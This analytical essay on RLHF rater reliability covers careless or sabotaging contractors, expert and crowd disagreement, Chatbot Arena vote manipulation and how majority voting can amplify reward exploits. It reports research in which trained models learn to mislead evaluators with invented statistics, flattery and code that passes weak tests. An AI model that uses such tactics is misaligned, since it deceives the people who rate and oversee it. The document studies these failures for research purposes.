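### Effort and honesty in paid work

Careful rating takes work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026), by Joseph Cox of 404 Media, describes contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts for OpenAI. They must summarise what they think the user wants before rating and critiquing several replies. Part of their job is to make the chatbot less sycophantic, so their attention is one of the defences against flattery that wins raters' approval.

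Some contractors use AI to do their rating. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for this, and one of the contractors admitted doing it. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, said that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

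A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, described two of the kinds of poor rater in this account. They would pay no attention and "choose randomly", or pick the worst output to sabotage the training. They also doubted it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too.

These anonymous accounts come from only a few people, so they aren't reliable evidence of how common such behaviour is. Dismissals are also a poor guide, because they include only the people reviewers caught. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast completion, and are instructed not to use AI detection tools.

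The arithmetic partly supports the fourth contractor's doubt. If one rater in twenty always voted against their own honest judgment, a 60% win rate would fall to 59% and the score difference would fall from 0.41 to 0.36. That would weaken the reward for good answers without creating a reward for bad ones. Only far more saboteurs, or saboteurs with a shared target, could reverse the result.

Time pressure is probably a more common problem than sabotage. The technology branch of the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. More than half of those who receive an estimated time for each task said it is often too short to do the task accurately. Eighty-seven percent said they regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training. Median pay was $15 an hour.

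The union represents these workers and campaigns for better conditions, and people with complaints may be more likely to answer its survey. The respondents also do many kinds of data work besides comparing chatbot responses. Still, a lack of time could plausibly lead even a conscientious person to take shortcuts.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same items

Researchers can also examine label quality by having different kinds of people judge the same responses. MultiPref was built for this, with labels from two crowdworkers and two experts for each of its 10,461 comparisons. The experts hold a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), and about 26% of all the labels are ties.

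Agreement between raters is low. Zhang and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, and found 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. But they sort disagreements into four broad kinds, and only one of these consists of real errors.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, asked whether the experts in MultiPref reach different verdicts from the crowdworkers. Each group had only two people, and the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of comparisons, leaving no clear expert verdict. Jha kept the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. On 23.6% of these, the two groups gave different verdicts. Usually one group had called a tie, but on 9.2% they named opposite winners.

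Ordinary noise could produce the 9.2% even if experts saw nothing that the crowd missed. Suppose every expert and every crowdworker picked the better response 82% of the time, and nobody called a tie. Two experts would occasionally agree on the wrong answer, and so would two crowdworkers. When both pairs were unanimous, they would pick opposite winners about 9% of the time.

In MT-Bench, a second dataset, the benchmark's builders and a group of recruited experts judged the same items. Jha found that these two expert groups chose opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 items where each group was unanimous, about the same rate as between experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref.

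Much of the disagreement also cancels when averaged. Jha ranked the six models behind the MultiPref responses separately by experts' and crowdworkers' labels and got the same order. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed a model's win rate by less than three percentage points. This is reassuring about rankings of a few models, although Jha calculates that with twenty models at least one would almost certainly change places. The result is less reassuring about exploits, because if all six models invent statistics equally often, a group of raters that likes invented statistics will not change the ranking, but a reward model trained on that group's labels could still learn to reward invented statistics.

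Experts and crowdworkers differ more clearly on narrower questions. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts and lay raters judged a chatbot's emotional support. Two experts agreed strongly on how soothing a reply was (0.80), fairly strongly on how well it helped the user see a problem differently (0.69), and less on how far it endorsed the user's view (0.40). The figures for pairs of lay raters were 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08. The paper uses different agreement statistics for the two groups, so the exact gap means little, but the lay raters plainly agreed less. Both groups agreed least on endorsement, which is close to sycophancy, and the lay raters barely agreed on it at all.

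*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports a result closer to the case of a fooled minority. When the typical expert found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw it as validating or understanding in 48% of the conversations. No two experts split in this way. The 48% figure depends on how many crowdworkers judged each reply, since a larger group is more likely to include at least one who approves. If three had judged each reply independently, 48% would mean that about one crowdworker in five approved.

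The widest gap appears in ratings of summaries. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared the crowd's median scores with those of experts. On whether a summary was consistent with its source, the agreement score was −0.35, which is worse than chance. Gemma 3, one of the language models tested, scored 0.65 against the same experts. The crowd also did not distinguish between the four qualities it was supposed to rate separately. An invented statistic would make a summary inconsistent with its source, so averaging crowd scores like these would give little protection against it.

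Crowdworkers also do worse than language models at text classification, which does not involve preferences between responses. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers classification tasks from 14 papers. Crowdworkers' agreement with the human coders averaged 0.20, compared with 0.33 for language models.

Results like these complicate the story of the dismissed contractors, because a chatbot's label is not necessarily worse than a hurried person's. But when Jha tested three language models on MultiPref, all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. If many contractors used the same model, its mistakes would also recur across their labels, whereas different people's mistakes might have cancelled out.

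### How reliable are individual raters?

Measuring a rater's accuracy requires a correct answer, and preference data rarely contain one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, call this the main obstacle to checking raters' work, since two people can legitimately prefer different responses. They cite earlier reports of noise above 20% in many preference datasets.

One substitute is to check raters against more carefully verified labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people who relabeled a verified set without AI tools matched the verified labels 76% to 81% of the time, so they differed on roughly one label in five. These figures don't show how the differences were spread among individuals.

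Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimated the reliability of each of MultiPref's 227 raters. They assumed that every comparison has a hidden correct verdict (the first response, the second or a tie), then looked for the verdicts and individual reliability scores that together best explain all the labels. The average reliability was 0.65, where random guessing would give about 0.33. Most raters fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Some scored below 0.4, but Huang and colleagues found that these raters had mostly labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. *RE-PO* (2025) reports a similar exercise with the same raters.

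As in PluriHarms, the distribution has a single peak, with no separate group of bad raters. Huang and colleagues also applied the method to HelpSteer2 and got scores from 0.48 to 0.70. That dataset does not identify its raters, so the team treated each position in the list of labels as one person, and these scores may not describe any real individual.

These scores measure agreement, so they can be used to estimate accuracy only if raters' mistakes are mostly independent. When most raters share a mistake, the method treats it as the correct verdict and gives lower scores to the raters who avoided it.

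### Careless votes in chatbot rankings

Public voting sites have even less control over their raters. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) simulated how careless and hostile voters could affect the rankings.

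The study treated 55,000 real votes on 64 models as correct, then replaced some of them with random votes and tracked the ranks of three models. With 10% random votes, one model rose five places, another fell five, and the third stayed where it was. Noise would move models in both directions, and each rank rested on fairly little data, since the three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the votes. When the same share of votes deliberately favoured the model being tracked, all three models rose by at least four places.

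Hostile voting requires knowing which anonymous reply came from which model. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that recognised replies from each of their three models at least 91% of the time. To test the site's defences, they had a program submit 100 prompts and vote on the replies, always for a tie to avoid distorting the real rankings. The site's bot checks did not stop it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists limits on votes per internet address and detection of malicious users among Chatbot Arena's safeguards. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes work with the site on stronger ones. Such measures detect bots better than they detect people who vote carelessly because they are bored.

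The 10% in these simulations is an assumption. Zhao and colleagues say they had no way to estimate how many real voters are careless. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, have the same problem with the comparisons that ChatGPT sometimes shows its users. They model attentive and casual users, and must infer each user's attentiveness from the votes.

Disagreement does not reliably identify careless raters either. Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science students who were keen on the subject, gave them unlimited time and let them ask questions. The students rated answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on qualities like reasoning and organisation. Agreement among them ranged from slightly below chance to 0.27. Filtering raters by agreement on such questions would therefore remove conscientious people along with careless ones.

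### Steady raters can still be fooled

None of these measurements gives a value for ε, the share of raters who fall for an exploit. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater can apply a mistaken standard with perfect consistency. A rater who prefers the answer with the invented statistic every time they see the pair would pass any test of consistency, while one who is unaffected by the statistic and picks at random would fail, even though the second rater gives the exploit no advantage.

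Filtering for consistency can therefore backfire. Suppose 10 raters in 100 are susceptible and the other 90 are neutral, and everyone judges the same pair of answers twice. The answers are identical except that one includes the statistic. A developer keeps only the raters who choose the same answer both times. All 10 susceptible raters stay, along with about 45 neutral raters who repeated their choice by chance, half of whom chose the answer with the statistic. The statistic's win rate rises from 55% to 59%, and its gain in reward from 0.20 to 0.37. In practice a developer would test consistency on many kinds of pairs, so the filter would also remove people who really are careless. Whether it helped would depend on whether the careless raters are also the susceptible ones, which the datasets above do not show.

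The gap between experts and crowdworkers has the same limitation. When they disagree about a response, the crowdworkers may have been fooled, the two groups may want different things from a chatbot, or one group may have made a mistake. To tell these apart, researchers need an experiment in which they know which answer is better, add the exploit themselves, and record which raters change their minds.

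## Are only some raters fooled, or most of them?

Wen and colleagues ran an experiment close to this ideal. They used RLHF to train models on questions and programming problems with known answers, then checked whether each evaluator made more mistakes about the trained models than about the untrained ones. The models found their own exploits during training instead of having them planted by the researchers, which makes the results more realistic but harder to analyze.

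### Wrong answers after training

In the reading task, a model picked one of two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Thirty-five hired readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for accuracy. The programmers earned $9 for a fully confident correct verdict and $1 for a fully confident wrong one.

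For the reading task, the team trained one model on a reward learned from Chatbot Arena votes and another on a reward learned from people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. The team had too little human data on programs to train a reward model, so it rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests supplied with each problem. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

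| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed human judgments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

The acceptance rates cover only problems that a model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems cannot explain the rise. Laziness cannot explain it either, because readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When the team instead rewarded models for being correct, acceptance of wrong answers rose much less.

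Some of the tactics resemble the invented statistic. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic figures, and the reader agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." One faulty program passed all four tests its evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full test set.

### Could a few gullible people explain it?

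Wen and colleagues checked whether a few especially gullible evaluators explained their results. Error rates rose for most evaluators in all three setups. The average rise was statistically significant in each, though only just for the ten programmers (p = 0.049).

The 71% in the table is not a reliable estimate of the share of readers who are susceptible, because each reader's error rate was measured very roughly. If one person judged each output, each reader saw only about seven outputs from each model. If training had raised every reader's true error rate by 15.6 points, the average rise in that setup, I roughly calculate that only around 70% of them would show a rise in their measured rate.

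 The observed 71% is therefore about what equal susceptibility would produce.

The average rise in acceptance of wrong answers is too large to have come from a very small minority, such as one evaluator in ten. Before training, readers accepted 41.0% of wrong answers, so a reader who started at that rate could rise by at most 59 points. If everyone started near the average, at least 41% of readers must have changed to produce the overall rise of 24.1 points. The same calculation gives at least 44% for the model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and at least 26% for programs.

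This doesn't show how many people fall for any single trick. A 24-point rise could mean that every reader falls for the arguments on a quarter of the questions, or that each argument fools a different quarter of the readers. A model with many tricks could fool nearly everyone even if each trick worked on only a few people.

The team also removed some of the most gullible people before the main experiment. It hired 45 readers and kept 35 after a training phase, dropping those with very low accuracy, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. It cut the programmers from 20 to 10, dropping people who were very careless or who cheated, for example by submitting ChatGPT-style verdicts. This strengthens the finding that attentive people can be misled, but it means the experiment can't compare careless evaluators with careful ones.

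Such an experiment is also more likely to find broad exploits than narrow ones. Broad exploits earn a larger reward, so training amplifies them more, and they are easier to detect. With about 100 wrong answers from each model, the difference between two acceptance rates typically has an error of around seven points. A tactic that fooled an extra 5% of readers would be hard to distinguish from that noise, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether narrow exploits also arise.

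### Who is easier to sway?

Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, which they list as a limitation. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) offers a partial answer from a study of people making decisions with personalised AI advice. Participants who rated their own expertise lower reported being more influenced, and their behaviour also suggested that they were more susceptible. The paper suggests that they had fewer grounds for contesting an argument that fitted their situation. However, self-rated expertise is different from tested ability, and the participants were taking advice rather than grading it.

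Participants readily recognised when the AI had tailored its argument to their circumstances, but acknowledged that the tailoring still influenced them. A rater who notices a tactic therefore won't necessarily vote against it.

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest sign of a distinct minority who rely too much on AI. It reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether news stories were true after seeing an AI's verdict and other people's judgments. The average participant gave the AI less weight than their own impression, but as much weight as the judgments of three to six other people. When the analysis allowed for different types of participant, it found that most gave the AI too little weight, while a minority gave it too much and simply followed it.

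In their model, small differences in trust can split people this way, even when trust varies smoothly from person to person. The model measures evidence in log-odds, the same scale as Bradley–Terry scores, so a source that is right with probability a has a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)). Someone who expects their own first impression to be right 70% of the time gives it a weight of 0.85. If they expect the AI to be right 65% of the time, its weight is 0.62 and they stick with their impression whenever the two conflict, but if they expect 75%, its weight is 1.10 and they follow the AI every time.

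Following the AI was often sensible in this experiment because the AI was more accurate than the participants. Fitting two groups to the data can also split a continuous spread in two, so the minority may not be clearly separate from the rest.

Heavy AI use does not seem to predict who is susceptible. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested whether sycophantic chatbots push frequent users' choices further apart. If anything, frequent users' choices converged more than other people's. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a review, cites earlier findings that women often rate flattering feedback more favourably than men. It also links self-esteem and scepticism to flattery, but partly because these traits affect how much flattery users elicit from a chatbot, rather than how strongly they respond to it.

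### What an average can hide

Most studies of flattery report only average effects. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 participants. Some participants read a reply about an imagined conflict, while others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Sycophantic replies left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet people rated those replies as better. A 2025 preprint with the same title covers two of the experiments. In these, sycophantic replies raised quality ratings by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale for imagined conflicts and 0.46 for real ones.

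The preprint's conclusion that "anyone" can be susceptible goes further than its evidence, which is that the effects barely changed when the team controlled for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. Random assignment already balances such traits between the groups, so controlling for them would leave the average effect about the same whether sycophancy swayed everyone or only a few. Testing whether particular traits change the effect is more informative, and the 2026 article reports that sycophancy had more influence on people with positive attitudes to AI and on those who saw the adviser as objective. But a susceptible minority could exist without sharing any trait that the team measured.

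A rise of 0.46 points in the mean rating could come from every rater adding about half a point or from 23% of raters adding two points. Only the second would widen the spread of ratings. If their standard deviation were normally 1.5, it would rise to about 1.7. Researchers could check for this wider spread in data they already have.

Choices between chatbots are similarly ambiguous. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. This could mean that 32% of people strongly preferred it and the rest chose at random, or that most people slightly preferred it.

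The participants' reasons suggest that their tastes really differ. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to cite its objectivity. Someone who knowingly prefers a warm listener has not been fooled, even if their approval trains a model in the same direction as a fooled rater's.

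Yes-or-no outcomes are a little more informative because they set a minimum on how many people changed. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that talking to a persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition. The conversations must have changed the decision of at least one person in eight, though the other seven may not have been affected. The number changed would be higher if the conversations also put some people off signing. But signing a petition is not the same as approving of a response, and the study found that effects on behaviour did not track effects on attitudes.

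Some people dislike flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who complained that constant validation made ChatGPT's feedback meaningless, and others who valued the validation as emotional support. These comments show that both groups exist, but not how large they are.

### When the person being flattered is the only rater

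Paid raters usually judge other people's conversations, while chatbot users judge their own and may be in a poor position to do so. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving system to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's values with the AI's, or lead to actions that did not reflect the user's own values.

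Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion, or a user might hand many decisions over to Claude. These are shares of conversations, not people, and they measure the potential for harm. In most cases the researchers could not tell whether harm followed.

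About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe potential for distortion. Vulnerability may not be the cause, because vulnerable users may also bring up more personal subjects, where such potential is more common. But the pattern suggests that susceptibility can depend on what is happening in someone's life as well as on lasting traits.

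Sharma and colleagues classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Because these were different conversations, the result does not show that the same user would have disliked a more careful reply. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

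The pattern partly reversed when users seemed to have acted on what Claude told them. Approval fell well below average for distorted value judgments and actions. This is partly to be expected, because the researchers identified many of these cases by the user's expressions of regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs still approved more often than average. Waiting longer before asking for a rating might therefore help when people discover their mistake, but not when they keep holding the false belief.

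The rarity of these conversations offers limited protection because, as with votes on an obscure subject, there are few neutral raters to dilute the approval. Suppose one conversation in a thousand involves a user who wants confirmation that their colleagues are plotting against them, and most such users reward a chatbot that agrees. The ratings from the other 999 conversations are for answers to different requests, so they don't offset this approval. Given enough examples, a reward model that takes the user's message as input can learn that agreement earns approval in this situation.

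Sharma and colleagues tested an Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, on 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses did not substantially change the share that encouraged distortion. The reward model therefore did not simply reproduce users' enthusiasm for such responses or push Claude towards them, but it was not a reliable safeguard against them either.

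Some responses in that test are also hard to call exploits. In one example, an overwhelmed user who has not eaten asks the assistant to decide what to do next. One reply tells the user to stop and eat, and another gives the same advice but leaves the decision to them. The reward model scores the first reply higher, and many sensible people would prefer it too.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's account of its withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how pooled approval can also mislead the people checking a model. Before launch, the company tried the update on a small number of users and compared measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the results looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well.

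Thumbs ratings had also been part of the training reward, so if users approved of flattery, both the training and the check would favour it. OpenAI had no dedicated sycophancy test that could have exposed the problem.

The experts did not clearly identify the exploit either. Their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Their doubts were a useful warning, but weak evidence that experts reliably recognise flattery that users miss.

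The published account does not show whether most test users liked the update a little or a minority liked it a lot. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says that no single default personality can suit 500 million weekly users, but neither point shows how approval was distributed.

### The missing experiment

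None of these studies isolates a tactic that a model learned from paid raters' labels and that fools only a minority of those raters. One experiment did produce a tactic aimed at a small minority, the 2% of users who were susceptible, but its users were simulated.

A study of moderate size could test for such a tactic in real raters. Once training had produced a suspected exploit, researchers could show each rater ten pairs of answers, with the answers in each pair identical except that one contained the exploit. A rater whom the exploit didn't influence would choose it all ten times only about once in a thousand attempts. Among 200 raters, 20 who always fell for it would stand out clearly from 180 who chose at random. Real raters would be less consistent, so the study would need more pairs. It would also have to include the people whom Wen and colleagues screened out.

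## Does majority voting remove the gain?

To protect the reward from a gullible minority, a developer could have a panel of raters judge each pair of answers and train only on the majority's verdict. This works only if the raters who aren't fooled object to the exploit, as when four raters on a panel of five outvote the one who is fooled. If the other raters are indifferent to the exploit, voting makes its gain larger.

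Take the invented statistic again, with one rater in ten susceptible. If the other nine always choose the plain answer, a panel of five backs the statistic only when it happens to include at least three susceptible raters. The chance of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009,

or 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single rater.

If the other nine vote at random, nobody reliably outvotes the susceptible raters. A panel with no susceptible member backs the statistic half the time. With one susceptible member, the statistic needs two votes from the other four, which it gets 69% of the time. With two, it needs one vote from the other three, which it gets 88% of the time. Averaged over all possible panels, the statistic wins 59% of verdicts, up from 55% for single raters. The Bradley–Terry gain rises from 0.20 to 0.38.

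| How the other nine in ten vote | Single rater | Panel of three | Panel of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| They flip coins | 55% | 57% | 59% |
| They choose the statistic 40% of the time | 46% | 44% | 43% |
| They always object | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

When the developer draws panels at random and each has an odd number of members, the answer that most individual raters prefer is also more likely to win the panel's vote. Voting widens that answer's lead but never changes which answer is ahead. It therefore suppresses only exploits that were already losing, which averaging would also have penalised, though less severely.

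Larger panels exaggerate small leads more. A panel of three multiplies a small lead by 1.5, a panel of five by about 1.9, and a panel of 101 by about 8. With 101 raters per panel and nine in ten raters choosing at random, the statistic would win 84% of verdicts.

### The reward model still averages

Each panel returns one verdict, but the reward model learns from thousands of verdicts on different prompts. It fits the share of panels that preferred answers with an invented statistic, just as it would fit the share of individual raters without voting. The averaging therefore still happens, after the vote.

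In the earlier example, the starting model invented a statistic in 1% of its answers, and training with τ at 0.05 raised that to 36%. The figure is 81% if three-person panels give the verdicts and 95% if five-person panels do.

These figures assume that the developer does not change τ. Voting also increases the reward for real improvements. A helpful example that wins 60% of individual choices wins 68% of verdicts from panels of five, and its score advantage rises from 0.41 to 0.77. Nearly doubling every score difference has nearly the same effect as halving τ, so a developer who adjusts the penalty to limit how far the model drifts would probably undo much of the change. But the exploit would still be worth about half as much as the helpful example, with or without the vote.

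Voting does help features that almost everyone likes. A 90% win rate becomes 99%, and the score difference slightly more than doubles, from 2.20 to 4.75. For small leads, it nearly doubles.

Panels also need more labels per pair. With one rater per pair, 1,000 labels cover 1,000 pairs, and the statistic's 5-point lead is about 3.2 times the typical error. With panels of five, the same labels cover only 200 pairs, and the lead grows to 9.3 points but is only 2.6 times the typical error. A small dataset of panel verdicts therefore makes the exploit, like any modest improvement, a little harder to learn.

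### Ties and abstentions

So far every rater has had to choose an answer. Now suppose that raters may call a tie, that neutral raters always do, and that nobody objects to the statistic. If tie votes are ignored, a single fooled rater decides the panel's verdict. When 10% of raters are fooled, a panel of five has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one. The other 59% of panels tie, and no panel prefers the plain answer.

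The reward then depends on how the developer treats tied pairs. If a tie counts as half a win for each answer, the statistic's win rate is 70% and its gain is 0.87. If the developer discards ties, every remaining label favours the statistic. The Bradley–Terry formula gives no finite score for a 100% win rate, so only the limits of the data and training would limit the reward. A few objectors would make the score finite. If 2% of raters object, 38% of panels back the statistic and 6% reject it, and the gain after discarding ties is still 1.79.

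A stricter rule would require more than half of the whole panel to approve, so an abstention would count as a refusal. Without objectors, the statistic then wins 0.9% of verdicts, as it did when everyone else objected. This reduces the gain to about 0.02, but only if the developer keeps the undecided pairs as ties. If the developer discards them, the few remaining labels still all favour the statistic.

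Ties are common when raters can approve more than one answer. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), panels of three Malaysian participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 85 of 107 prompts, at least two responses had majority approval. Picking one winner per prompt made response A look dominant, with 57 wins to B's 36, although B had slightly more approvals overall. With only three voters, the top responses must often have had equal support, so the rule for breaking ties may explain part of A's lead. When support is this close, a small exploit could change the winner on many prompts.

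### When the mean and the median disagree

In a comparison, the average and the majority always favour the same answer and differ only in how strongly. With scores, they can point in opposite directions. Suppose all raters would give the plain answer the same score. The statistic then earns 3 extra points from 10% of them and loses 0.2 points from each of the other 90%. The mean changes by

0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 0.2 = +0.12,

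while the median, the score in the middle when all scores are in order, falls by 0.2. A reward model trained on mean scores would learn to invent statistics, and one trained on medians would learn not to.

The median is less protective when the other raters are indifferent. Real scores are spread out, so the median rises when some raters move from below it to above it. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 and the statistic adds 3 points for 10% of raters, the median rises by 0.20, compared with 0.30 for the mean. The median does limit the effect of large increases, because it could not rise by more than about 0.21 however many points those raters added.

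Some developers use a rule between averaging and majority voting. For *HelpSteer2*, a set of ratings from Nvidia, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) started with three annotators per response and added two more if their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. They then kept the three scores in closest agreement. Suppose the team averages those three and rounds the result, as it did for its later preference labels. Suppose also that 10% of raters are fooled and the rest all give the same score. A tactic that adds 2 points to each fooled rater's score would then raise the final score more, on average, than one that adds 3, because a 2-point gap doesn't bring in the extra annotators, who would usually outvote a fooled rater.

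| Points added by each fooled rater | Gain in the plain mean | Gain under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

If the fooled rater gives one extra point, rounding usually removes it. Three extra points trigger the addition of two more raters, and the fooled rater's score is then usually dropped as an outlier. Two extra points are too few to bring in more raters but enough to round the average up, so the rule strengthens the exploit. In real data the other scores would vary, making these thresholds less sharp, but the example shows that removing outliers does little to correct moderately inflated scores.

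### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 68% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

For the invented statistic, the plain answer is the right choice, but the average rater picks it only 45% of the time. Because that is below half, the theorem implies that a majority vote does worse than a single rater, and a panel of five gets it right 41% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that a very large group needs only its members' average accuracy to be above one half. On this pair, susceptible raters are never right, neutral raters are right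 half the time and objectors are always right. Their average is above one half only if objectors outnumber susceptible raters, which is the same condition as for averaging.

Independence fails as well, even if raters never talk to each other, because voters who see the same misleading evidence tend to make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma that fits exploits closely. Across all pairs of answers, raters may well be right most of the time, but their errors cluster on the pairs that contain an exploit, so their votes fail Condorcet's independence condition. For one particular pair with the statistic, randomly chosen raters do vote independently, but they fail his other condition because they are no longer right more than half the time.

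Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". It allows for misleading cases, provided that helpful ones are at least as common. Voting can therefore raise overall accuracy while lowering it on the pairs that contain an exploit. Suppose raters are right 60% of the time on 95% of pairs and 45% of the time on the 5% that contain the statistic. Panels of five raise overall accuracy from 59% to 67% but lower accuracy on the pairs with the statistic from 45% to 41%. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would conclude that voting had worked. The theorem also assumes a fixed share of misleading cases, but training on the resulting reward produces more of them.

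*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI paper, offers a rough test of whether labelers' disagreements with researchers are independent. Hired labelers and the researchers chose between summaries of Reddit posts. Where several labelers judged the same pair, one labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice among three agreed 77% of the time. If each labeler had independently had a 72% chance of agreeing on every pair, the majority of three would have agreed 81% of the time. The lower actual figure suggests that labelers tended to disagree with the researchers on the same pairs. It doesn't show who was right, since the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on one set of comparisons.

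Raters on the same project also share training and instructions. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used one contractor for English-language questions, science and code, and another for other languages. The first contractor's annotators hedged less and more often called one response clearly better. The team suggests that this contractor may have trained its annotators, openly or not, to judge more strongly, although the prompts also differed. If training can shift a whole workforce's judgments, adding more of its members to each panel won't correct the shift.

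### How datasets combine labels

Nvidia's first HelpSteer dataset had one annotator per response. Nvidia collected more labels for the dataset's successor, but the company and its contractor excluded about half of all annotations, including those from annotators who consistently disagreed with others.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* applied a similar rule to comparisons. Each annotator scored a pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), and could not call a tie. The team averaged the three most similar scores for each pair and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three scores were more than 2 points apart, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. For example, they would drop a pair with scores of −1, −1 and +1, because the average is −1/3.

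This filter can strengthen an exploit more than a simple vote does. Suppose three annotators judge the pair with the invented statistic, each with only a slight preference. The filter keeps the pair only if all three agree. If one rater in ten is susceptible and the rest are neutral, all three choose the statistic 16.6% of the time and the plain answer 9.1% of the time. The statistic wins 65% of the pairs that are kept, and its gain is 0.60, three times the gain from individual labels. With five annotators, the three most similar scores all come from the majority, so the rule becomes a majority vote with a gain of 0.38.

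*HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that an agreement score rose from 0.49 to 0.88 after the filtering, and treats this as a sign of reliable data. But filtering out disagreement raises agreement whether or not the labels are any good. If three people labeled each pair by flipping coins, they would appear to agree perfectly once only the pairs on which all three matched were kept.

Wang and colleagues kept the same rule for the 40,476 comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference, and excluded pairs that rounded to zero when training the reward model. They also encouraged annotators to check facts online and asked them to justify each choice in a sentence or two. Those instructions may protect against invented statistics more than the voting does. If 20% of raters look for the survey and object, 10% are fooled and the rest are neutral, the statistic wins 45% of individual choices. Taking the majority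 vote of five raters then lowers its win rate to 41%.

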